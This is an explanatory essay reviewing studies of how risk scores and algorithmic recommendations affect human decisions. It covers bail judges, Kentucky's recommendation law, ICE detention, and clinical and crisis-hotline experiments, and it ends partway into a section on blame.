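*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. If the new-arrest score is 6, the report recommends detention. Otherwise it recommends release, sometimes with regular check-ins. The report recommends detention for about 16% of defendants.

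Judges released 83% of defendants overall. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Judges still overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

These override rates don't show whether the judges assessed risk more accurately than the score, since some overrides may reflect only a different personal threshold for detention. The records are also incomplete. A defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a crime outside, so nobody can observe whether a particular detention was necessary.

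Angelova and colleagues deal with the difference in thresholds by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, the comparison is with a rule that releases the 90% with the lowest scores. The measure is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}.$$

$M_j$ is the misconduct rate for judge $j$, the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest. The cutoff $s(j)$ is the score at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the misconduct rate if everyone at or below that score were released. If a judge ranks defendants as the algorithm does, the difference $M_j - M_{s(j)}$ is zero, whatever release rate the judge prefers. A positive difference means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

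Court records contain $M_j$, but $M_{s(j)}$ includes people whom judges actually detained. The researchers estimate it in five steps:

1. Choose a cutoff and take all the defendants at or below it. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so each judge should receive a similar mix of these defendants.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of this group the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
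3. Plot these pairs, draw a straight line through them, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone free.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, and compare each judge with the estimate for the judge's own release rate.
5. Correct the results for chance, since judges with few cases can look unusually good or bad by luck.

Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of the defendants below a cutoff, and the misconduct rates among those released are 12%, 13% and 13.5%. Extending the line through these points suggests that the rate would be 14% if everyone below the cutoff were released. If another judge releases the same share of all defendants as that rule would, but has a misconduct rate of 16%, that judge's rate is 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm's.

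In the real data, the misconduct rate would have been an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone, and 13.8% if they had released only the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, just over 80% of the total. The actual rate was 15.9%. At judges' existing release rates, the misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

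The evidence for the 90% figure is much stronger than for the 69% figure, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The comparison with random choice is also easy to misread, because releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants but raised total misconduct. Out of 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom about 132 missed court or had a new arrest. If judges had released all 1,000, about 147 would have.

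The method depends on extending the lines to people whom judges detained. Without using the random assignment of cases, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved. Using random assignment narrows this range, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

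These judges also had little chance to learn information that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's example, who learns from a defendant's answers, would have better reason to override the algorithm. The results may therefore understate how well judges override the algorithm in courts that hold longer hearings.

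### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Because the estimates for individual judges are noisy, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and everyone else. The first group had 3.5 points more misconduct than the algorithm would have had at the same release rates, and the second had 1.5 points less.

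The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court couldn't have told them apart by monitoring override rates. Their release rates also dropped by nearly the same amount at the cutoff. They differed in which defendants they released, like Judge A and Judge B in the invented example. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree didn't predict performance. Previous work in law enforcement was the only background characteristic that did, and former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

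To see where the difference came from, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Both groups therefore seem to have used the algorithm's inputs similarly, but only the better group gained from the other information they had.

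The weaker judges were less likely than the better judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors on the report, such as a threat to a victim, which do predict misconduct. They were also more easily swayed by unrelated events. After a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate dropped by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

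In a survey of the judges about setting money bail, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also more likely to require supervision or conditions about drugs and alcohol, and less likely to set money bail. These are correlations, so training other judges to copy these habits might not make their decisions equally good.

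### A randomised trial with one judge

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool that courts combine with a locally chosen grid, in a randomised trial. At the first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money. The judge saw the tool's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases and decided the others without them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) is an early account of the experiment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

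The researchers could calculate the recommendation even when the judge never saw it. In those cases, the judge's decision matched the recommendation about 70% of the time. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement in cases with the tool would have occurred without it.

The tool did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. False positives can't be identified from the records, for the same reason as in the mid-Atlantic study, but randomisation lets researchers measure the change in them.

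If defendants are randomly divided into two groups of 1,000, one decided with the tool and one without, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 620 of these people without the tool and to 600 with it, the tool has led to 20 more false positives. This difference can be calculated without knowing the total number of such people. By this method, the judge's overall error rate was essentially unchanged when the tool was available.

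No group of defendants had their bail set by the tool alone, so its performance is harder to estimate. Where the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge imposed cash bail, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. They concluded that following the tool automatically would have led to less accurate decisions than the judge's and more unnecessary cash bail. The judge also did better than a large language model they tested as a replacement.

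This result can be consistent with the mid-Atlantic finding that the algorithm beat most judges, because the two studies test different things. Angelova and colleagues adjust the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, so they test only how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendation as the county issued it, including the county's cutoffs. When the tool and the judge disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher. A tool that ranks people well can still produce many false positives if the local grid recommends cash bail too readily, and recommending signature bonds for a wider range of scores might fix that without changing the scores themselves.

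The trial's main limitation is that it covers only one judge. That judge may resemble the 10% in the mid-Atlantic city who beat the algorithm, or may be unusually hard to influence. Random assignment makes the comparison between cases with and without the tool fair, but it can't show how other judges would respond. Cash bail also isn't the same as detention, since some defendants pay it and go home. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, and the final analysis of the trial is still to come.

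### Errors or other aims

These comparisons measure how well judges predict misconduct or crime. A judge who cares about something else can look like a bad predictor even when making the decision they intended. In sentencing, judges may legitimately consider how much a person is to blame and how prison would affect them, as well as the risk of another crime.

A judge who thinks that failing to lock up a 35-year-old who reoffends is three times as bad as locking up one who wouldn't have will have a personal threshold of 25% for that defendant. If the judge thinks an unnecessary prison term does twice as much harm to a 20-year-old as to the 35-year-old, the threshold for the younger defendant is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. The judge will imprison the 35-year-old at a risk of 30% and spare the 20-year-old at a risk of 35%. Someone who assumes that the judge is trying only to lock up the riskiest people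 will count this as a mistake, though the judge may have estimated both risks correctly.

Virginia judges behaved similarly. Stevenson and Doleac find that defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence. Younger defendants' sentences were also about 23% shorter in an analysis in the published article's appendix, which adjusts for differences between judges and uses a second measure of risk. The tool worked against young defendants, because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. After it was introduced, their incarceration rate rose by about 4 points relative to that of older defendants. Simulations in the appendix suggest that the relative increase would have been 8 to 16 points if judges had fully complied with the tool, depending on which sentences replaced prison.

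Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the pattern of departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". US courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and every state has a separate justice system for children. The 2019 draft also found that judges were more lenient to women and to people without jobs. They may have been concerned about separating mothers from their children, or sympathetic to people who broke the law out of poverty.

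Researchers may have overestimated how much algorithms can improve on judges' decisions. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm that decided pretrial detention cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. An algorithm that only advises judges will not achieve all of that reduction if the judges don't want to jail 19-year-olds, however accurate it is.

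But the Virginia data can't rule out that judges are lenient toward young defendants by mistake. A judge who underestimates how often young people reoffend would make the same decisions as one who knows the risk and accepts it. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to ask judges to estimate each defendant's risk before sentencing. The leniency would look like a choice if the estimates for young defendants were accurate, but at least some of it would be a mistake if they were too low.

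Not all of the departures look like mercy. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others with the same risk score and guideline sentence, even after the researchers allowed for a second risk estimate that included race as a predictor. It is hard to think of a legitimate aim that would justify this. A court that defends every override as an exercise of judgement is defending these longer sentences as well as the leniency to young people.

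Judges might also depart from a score to protect the court's standing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines this motive in pretrial decisions and argues that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them. A judge with this concern could ignore a score that defendants or the public would find hard to accept, even if it was accurate on average.

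The objection is weaker against the bail results, because the law in the mid-Atlantic city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still have pursued other aims, and Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too. Angelova and colleagues therefore ran several tests for other motives.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent offences. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. So it doesn't seem that judges did worse because they cared mostly about violent crime and less about missed hearings. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the less accurate judges don't seem to have given up accuracy to treat racial groups more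 equally.

A judge who favours young defendants as a group will release more of them than the algorithm would, but should still release the safest ones first. The researchers therefore compared judges with the algorithm among young defendants alone, at the same release rate, so that this leniency would not count against the judge. They did the same for groups defined by race, education and the severity of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

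Judges could still have aims that vary within these groups. A judge might release a high-scoring defendant who cares for a sick parent, or one who would lose a job after a week in jail, and the records would include the score and the release but not the reason. But this kind of leniency would not explain why the weaker judges detained more people after hearing about an unrelated defendant's violent crime.

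## Is it the score or the attached recommendation that moves people?

Both move people. In Kentucky, judges were stricter with defendants whose scores were just above the cutoff between "low" and "moderate" risk, even when the recommendation was the same for both levels. They also became more lenient when the state attached a recommendation to risk levels they already knew. In experiments, people often follow the same advice more closely when it is worded as an instruction than as a description of risk, though this doesn't always make their decisions worse.

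Many evaluations can't separate the effect of the score from that of the recommendation because they measure the effect of a whole policy. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Bonds that required no money became 6.5% more common and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted longer than two months.

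### A recommendation added to an existing score

Kentucky used risk scores before it attached recommendations to them. After an arrest, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. Albright calls a decision not to require money "lenient bail". McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man who couldn't pay bail of $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

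The score came from 12 yes-or-no questions and ran from 0 to 24. Defendants got 7 points if they already had a case pending and 2 if they had no verified local address. Officers converted the total into a risk level of low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). They told judges the level but not the points, so a judge who heard "moderate" didn't know whether the score was 6 or 13.

A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended lenient bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk, meaning those with a score below 14. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the questions, points or risk levels. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

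If recommendations influence judges only by informing them about risk, this law should have had no effect on their decisions. The recommendation followed automatically from the risk level, so a judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing more about that person from it.

### Before and after the law

Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions made from March 2011 to June 2013, while the scoring method stayed the same. The law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences because this change might have altered the mix of defendants at the same time as the recommendation changed.

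One of the two designs, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups changed over time. Low- and moderate-risk defendants received a new recommendation in June 2011, but high-risk defendants did not. A general push to reduce jail numbers would probably have made lenient bail more common in both groups. Subtracting the high-risk group's change from the other group's change removes such shared influences and leaves the effect of the recommendation.

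Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail. That share then rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly 50%. The effect appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Lenient bail rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60% among defendants with a score of 0. It rose by 10.1 points from 18% among those with a score of 13, a much larger proportional change.

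Rates of lenient bail for high-risk defendants hardly changed. In Virginia, judges seem to have offset their leniency below the cutoff by becoming stricter above it, but in Kentucky the recommendation increased leniency overall. Judges still often overrode it. The rate of lenient bail rose 15 points, from 31% to 46%, so more than half of the defendants recommended for lenient bail did not get it.

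The design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the law. They showed no sign of diverging before it took effect, but Albright could check this over a period of less than three months, because Kentucky had revised the scoring in March 2011.

### At the cutoff itself

The other design, difference-in-discontinuities (the subtraction described earlier), covers only cases with scores close to 14. After the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above it. Defendants just below the cutoff also had the recommendation, were labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and were less likely to have a previous felony conviction (about 40% had one, compared with 60% above the cutoff).

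The differences in labels and criminal records also existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 points. Subtracting that from the later jump leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Of defendants with a score of 14, 16% received lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

However, the label's effect may have differed between the two periods, because discussing the level on the phone was optional until the law required it. If some judges did not hear the levels before then, part of the 6.2 points came from the label "moderate" rather than the recommendation.

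Albright estimated the size of this problem using the other boundary, between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same.

| Boundary | What changes there after June 2011 | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 5 and 6 | Label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Between 13 and 14 | Label, recommendation, felony records | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

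At the lower boundary, the jump before the law was 80% of its later size (7.9 divided by 9.9). This suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Let $R$ be the effect of the recommendation, $L$ the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high", and $F$ the effect of the difference in felony records, all in percentage points. The jumps at the upper boundary are then

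$$\text{before: } 0.8L + F = 6.5, \qquad \text{after: } R + L + F = 12.7.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R = 6.2 - 0.2L.$$

A shorter criminal record should not make judges stricter, so $F$ is at least zero and $L$ is at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1. The effect of the recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for marginal cases. In a November 2024 version of the paper, Albright had given a single figure of 40%.

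By this estimate, the recommendation accounts for a third to a half of the jump at a score of 14 after the law, and labels and criminal records account for the rest. The 9.9-point jump at the lower boundary suggests that a label can have a large effect even when the recommendation is the same. Judges granted lenient bail at similar rates across the moderate range (scores of 6 to 13), probably because they couldn't easily tell these defendants apart.

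The 30–40% range is less certain than it looks because it accounts for uncertainty about how many judges used the levels but not for chance variation in the estimates, which is especially large for the short period before the law. It also assumes that judges had used the levels equally often at both boundaries.

Albright ran another check that avoids this arithmetic. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour and a score of 0, meaning the defendant had no convictions, no missed hearings and no pending case. These defendants were plainly low risk, so hearing the official level should have told the judge almost nothing. Yet the share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, which new information about risk can hardly explain.

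The study is less clear about why the recommendation influenced judges. Albright's explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they were following a recommendation, which resembles the penalty for deviating in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. But a statute also backed this recommendation, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Some may have followed it because the legislature asked them to, so a recommendation from a software supplier might have less effect. The study measures only bail decisions, so it can't show whether the extra leniency led to more missed hearings or new offences.

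### Why 14?

The scoring method did not require the recommendation to stop at 14. About 90% of cases fell below that score, although judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have applied only to scores below 4. A cutoff of 2 would have signalled that the state wanted judges to be stricter.

This choice affected which defendants were recommended for release. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), no verified address (2), a previous misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13, and the law recommends release without money bail. One previous felony conviction would add one point and remove the recommendation. With a cutoff of 4, even someone with only an unverified address and a previous misdemeanour conviction would not get the recommendation.

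Kentucky's legislature therefore used the cutoff to change how many people should have to post money, as well as to help judges pick the right people.

### When a release recommendation disappeared

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its recommendations in the opposite direction. Its officers use a risk-assessment tool when deciding whether to detain or release someone. The tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the release recommendation. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions before and after the change and found that releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

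Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers still almost never overrode it, doing so only slightly more often than before. When they did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

ICE also changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman can't separate the effect of the new scores from the effect of the missing recommendation. This makes the evidence for the power of recommendations weaker than it first looks. The tool also began referring cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, which may have removed another route to release. The Kentucky study is better evidence on this question because its scoring stayed fixed.

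The two settings also differ in that judges are independent, while ICE officers answer to supervisors who review their decisions. Hausman suggests this may be why officers so rarely overrode recommendations to detain. This oversight also let ICE change detention policy by changing its software, without announcing a new standard in a public law, as Kentucky did.

### The same advice as an instruction or a flag

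The Kentucky case shows the effect of adding a recommendation to a risk level. Experiments can go further by presenting the same model output in different words. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) did this with 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise.

Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and the participant chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it identified him as Muslim or didn't mention religion.

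Some participants decided without AI. The others received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. Using only 2,000 short example sentences, the researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The other version treated the groups alike.

They also varied the wording. Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". In the same situation, others saw a flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". Those participants saw no flag when the instruction would have recommended medical help.

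Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men. The table gives odds ratios for the groups that saw AI advice. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 1.5 would raise a 40% chance of calling the police to 50%.

| Comparison | Clinicians, instruction | Clinicians, flag | Non-experts, instruction | Non-experts, flag |
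|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American or white man, biased model | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Muslim man or religion not mentioned, biased model | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| Model suggested police or medical help, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Model suggested police or medical help, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.87 | 1.18 |

Biased instructions made both clinicians and non-experts more likely to call the police on African-American and Muslim men. Biased flags had no significant effect of this kind. Medical training gave little protection against the instructions, since the odds ratios for race were almost the same in the two groups.

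Wording the model's advice as an instruction rather than a flag clearly changed how closely clinicians followed it, but the effect on how they treated African-American men is less certain. For clinicians with the biased model, the plausible range for the effect of an instruction to call the police is 1.81 to 4.40, well above the range of 0.57 to 1.33 for a flag. The ranges for the effect of race overlap considerably (1.06 to 2.25 with instructions and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags).

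Clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased model. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged more calls overall. If so, clinicians who saw the flags could still notice the problem. Non-experts, however, did not respond significantly to flags from either model, so weaker influence can also mean that people ignore sound advice. The experiment measured disparities and agreement with the model, not how often participants made the right decision.

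Participants may also have had biases that the baseline did not detect. The summaries stated the man's race explicitly, and participants might have reacted differently had they inferred it from a name, a voice or a photograph.

### Why would a flag have less pull?

A flag also depends on a cutoff. In this experiment, the flag appeared whenever the model would otherwise have recommended police help, so both wordings divided the calls at the same point. They differed in how much the participant still had to decide.

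Suppose someone would call the police if the chance of violence was at least 25%. A flag would be enough for them to call if they knew it appeared only above 40%, but not if it appeared at 10%, because the risk could then be 12% or 60%. Participants saw neither the score nor the cutoff, so they couldn't tell how much risk a flag implied. Readers given an instruction don't have to work this out, because they are told that the risk is high enough to act. The instruction depends on the same hidden cutoff, but its wording doesn't prompt them to ask whether that cutoff matches their own.

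The two versions also differed in cases where the model's output did not indicate a need for police. One group received a recommendation for medical help, while the other saw no flag. The recommendation may have discouraged police calls more than the absence of a flag did, so part of the instruction's apparent strength could come from these cases.

*Owning Decisions*, a philosophy paper on responsibility for AI-supported decisions, calls systems "descriptive" if they provide evidence without recommending an action. It argues that these systems leave more of the value judgement to the human but still don't provide neutral information. The biased flags fit that description. They left the action to the participant, but someone had still determined which men the system would mark as dangerous.

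Research on automation makes a similar distinction. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a model in which people's dependence on an aid varies with four features, including whether the aid only diagnoses a situation or also advises an action. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* tested both kinds of aid with 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches in icy conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially with the command display.

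With only nine pilots per group, this is weak evidence on its own. But it is consistent with the hotline experiment's finding that bad advice does more damage when it comes as an instruction. Both kinds of display also helped the pilots when the advice was correct.

### Recommendations in trauma care

Instead of showing a flag or giving an instruction, a system can organise the facts of a case and leave out any conclusion. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* with 35 clinicians who treat severe injuries, from six US health systems.

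The clinicians watched 12 simulated cases based on real injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers chose difficult cases, in which a statistical model put the risk of needing one of these treatments near the middle of its range. A voice described each patient for about 90 seconds on average, and clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish. They had no AI support in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones as the voice reported them. In the remaining six, the same display added risk predictions and recommendations at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

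| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Information only, compared with no AI | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with no AI | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with information only | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

Information with recommendations was clearly better than no support. But the comparison in the last row, which would isolate the effect of adding recommendations, was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have left some doubt about that effect, because the risk predictions and recommendations appeared together.

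The timing also makes it hard to credit the recommendations with the whole improvement. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, clinicians answered and moved on before it appeared. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct recommendation in only 15. Final answers that clinicians chose while the voice was still speaking were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% in cases with information only, although the two displays were identical until the voice stopped. Clinicians who corrected early mistakes after seeing a recommendation would account for some of this gap, but too few did so to explain all of it. Chance or an easier mix of cases may have contributed.

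Wrong recommendations did not measurably reduce accuracy, unlike the wrong commands in the aviation study. The clinicians usually had an answer in mind before the recommendation arrived, so they could use it to check their own thinking. One emergency physician said that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. Twelve clinicians ignored the recommendations, and some worried about the legal consequences of overriding them.

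In interviews before the experiment, some physicians said they found probabilities and risk levels hard to interpret without a recommendation. One said that on seeing "medium risk" they would ask, "is it recommended, or is it not?" A display that showed only a risk level would have left that physician to decide what to do by guessing where someone else would put the cutoff.

### When a direct recommendation works better

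*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found an exception to the pattern in the hotline and aviation experiments, where softer advice appeared safer. In the study, 228 US critical care physicians chose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of five experts had already rated every option.

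Each physician received one of three kinds of AI advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without AI.

| Advice | Share of decisions rated optimal | Share if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
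| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the recommendations were often poor. But physicians did not do significantly better or worse with any type of advice than with none.

Physicians shown a recommendation chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI, and this increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good. But many others used a poor recommendation as a starting point and moved one step away from it, to a little more or less fluid or medication. Those nearby choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and most of them had seen a single recommendation.

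The options to avoid and the hotline flags were both soft advice, but the options to avoid were still instructions, because they discouraged particular treatments. When this advice was poor, physicians chose the discouraged treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI, and so passed over good options. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that a risk flag influences people less than an instruction does.

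It also helped that the physicians had 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case, so they could partly accept a recommendation and still improve on it. Participants in the hotline experiment could only send medical help or call the police, so they had no similar option to choose when the model was wrong.

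## Why would a cutoff weigh more than the information it carries?

When Kentucky attached recommendations to risk levels that judges already knew, the judges became more lenient, although they had learned nothing new about the defendants. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a cutoff might have this extra influence. People may fear blame for ignoring it, or a mistake may feel worse when it goes against advice. Seeing a score may also make people care more about risk, or they may misjudge what the advice implies. Some people instead ignore good advice because they don't want to look dependent on a machine.

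### Mistakes made against advice

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge wants to avoid the same two errors as everyone else, but suffers an extra loss when an error goes against the recommendation. If the tool recommends detention and the judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the judge's loss is $c_{II} + \Delta_{II}$ instead of $c_{II}$. If the tool recommends release and the judge detains someone who would have behaved well, the loss is $c_I + \Delta_I$ instead of $c_I$. Only the judge bears the extra losses $\Delta_I$ and $\Delta_{II}$, which don't change the harm to the defendant or the public.

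After a recommendation to detain, the judge's expected loss is $p\,(c_{II} + \Delta_{II})$ from release and $(1-p)\,c_I$ from detention. After a recommendation to release, it is $p\,c_{II}$ from release and $(1-p)(c_I + \Delta_I)$ from detention. Setting each pair equal gives two personal thresholds for detention where there used to be one:

$$p_{\text{told to detain}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}, \qquad p_{\text{told to release}} = \frac{c_I + \Delta_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_I}.$$

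The judge who thinks a wrongful release is three times as bad as a wrongful detention has $c_I = 1$, $c_{II} = 3$ and a usual threshold of 25%. If both extra losses are 1, the threshold falls to 20% after a recommendation to detain and rises to 40% after a recommendation to release. The table shows what this judge does at four levels of risk, where risk is the judge's own estimate after taking the recommendation into account.

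| Judge's estimate of the risk | Best decision by the judge's own values | Decision if told to release | Decision if told to detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | release | release | release |
| 22% | release | release | detain |
| 35% | detain | release | detain |
| 45% | detain | detain | detain |

The judge follows the tool's recommendation between 20% and 40%, and is confident enough to ignore it outside that range. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the range widens as the extra losses grow, until the judge departs from a recommendation only when certain that it is wrong.

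### How good information gets lost

Within that range, the judge's decision no longer depends on anything he or she knows about the defendant. A defendant who seemed sincere in court and has a 22% risk gets the same treatment as one who seemed evasive and has a 35% risk.

This can make a recommendation worse than none. Suppose a tool adds nothing to what the judge already knows, so its recommendations might as well be coin tosses. The judge sees 100 defendants with a 22% risk and 100 with a 35% risk. Without the tool, the judge releases the first group and detains the second, for an expected loss of 66 + 65 = 131. With the tool, the judge follows the coin, and half of each group gets the wrong decision. The expected loss rises by 20%, to 157. A judge who suffered no extra loss for disagreeing would ignore the coin and still lose only 131.

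The damage is greatest in hard cases, where either decision could easily be wrong and the wish to avoid the extra loss from an error against advice can outweigh everything else. If the judge can tell what a defendant will do, disagreeing carries no risk of error, so that extra loss doesn't affect the decision.

Extra losses can also do good if the judge and the tool's designers disagree about values. Suppose a legislature wants judges to detain at a 25% risk, but one judge thinks a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful detention and detains at 10%. If $\Delta_I$ is 2, a recommendation to release raises that judge's threshold to 3/12, the legislature's 25%. So whether the extra influence of Kentucky's recommendation distorted judges' decisions or corrected them depends partly on whether the legislature or the judges had the better view of how much risk justifies money bail.

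### When a bare score acts as a recommendation

The same thing can happen without an explicit recommendation. A doctor who sees a high risk score may take it as advice to order a test, and worry about having to explain a missed diagnosis.

McLaughlin and Spiess show this by changing their example in which a judge and an algorithm each receive a random number between 0 and 1. The chance of a bad outcome is now the average of the two numbers, and each of the two errors has a loss of 1. The judge sees the algorithm's exact score, which estimates the risk from the algorithm's number alone, and reads any score above 50% as advice to detain.

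If the algorithm's number is 0.49, its score is 49.5%, and the judge should release when their own number is at most 0.51. If the algorithm's number is 0.51, its score is 50.5%, and the judge should release when their own number is at most 0.49. But if releasing someone against the implied advice carries an extra loss of 1, a judge who sees the 50.5% score releases only when their own number is below about 0.16. The one-point rise in the score then lowers the release rate from 51% to about 16%, instead of to 49%.

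The extra loss could also grow steadily with the score instead of starting at a cutoff. Judges would still rely too much on the score, but their decisions would not jump at any one value. A regression discontinuity study would then find no effect, even though the score was distorting decisions across its whole range.

### Blame from other people

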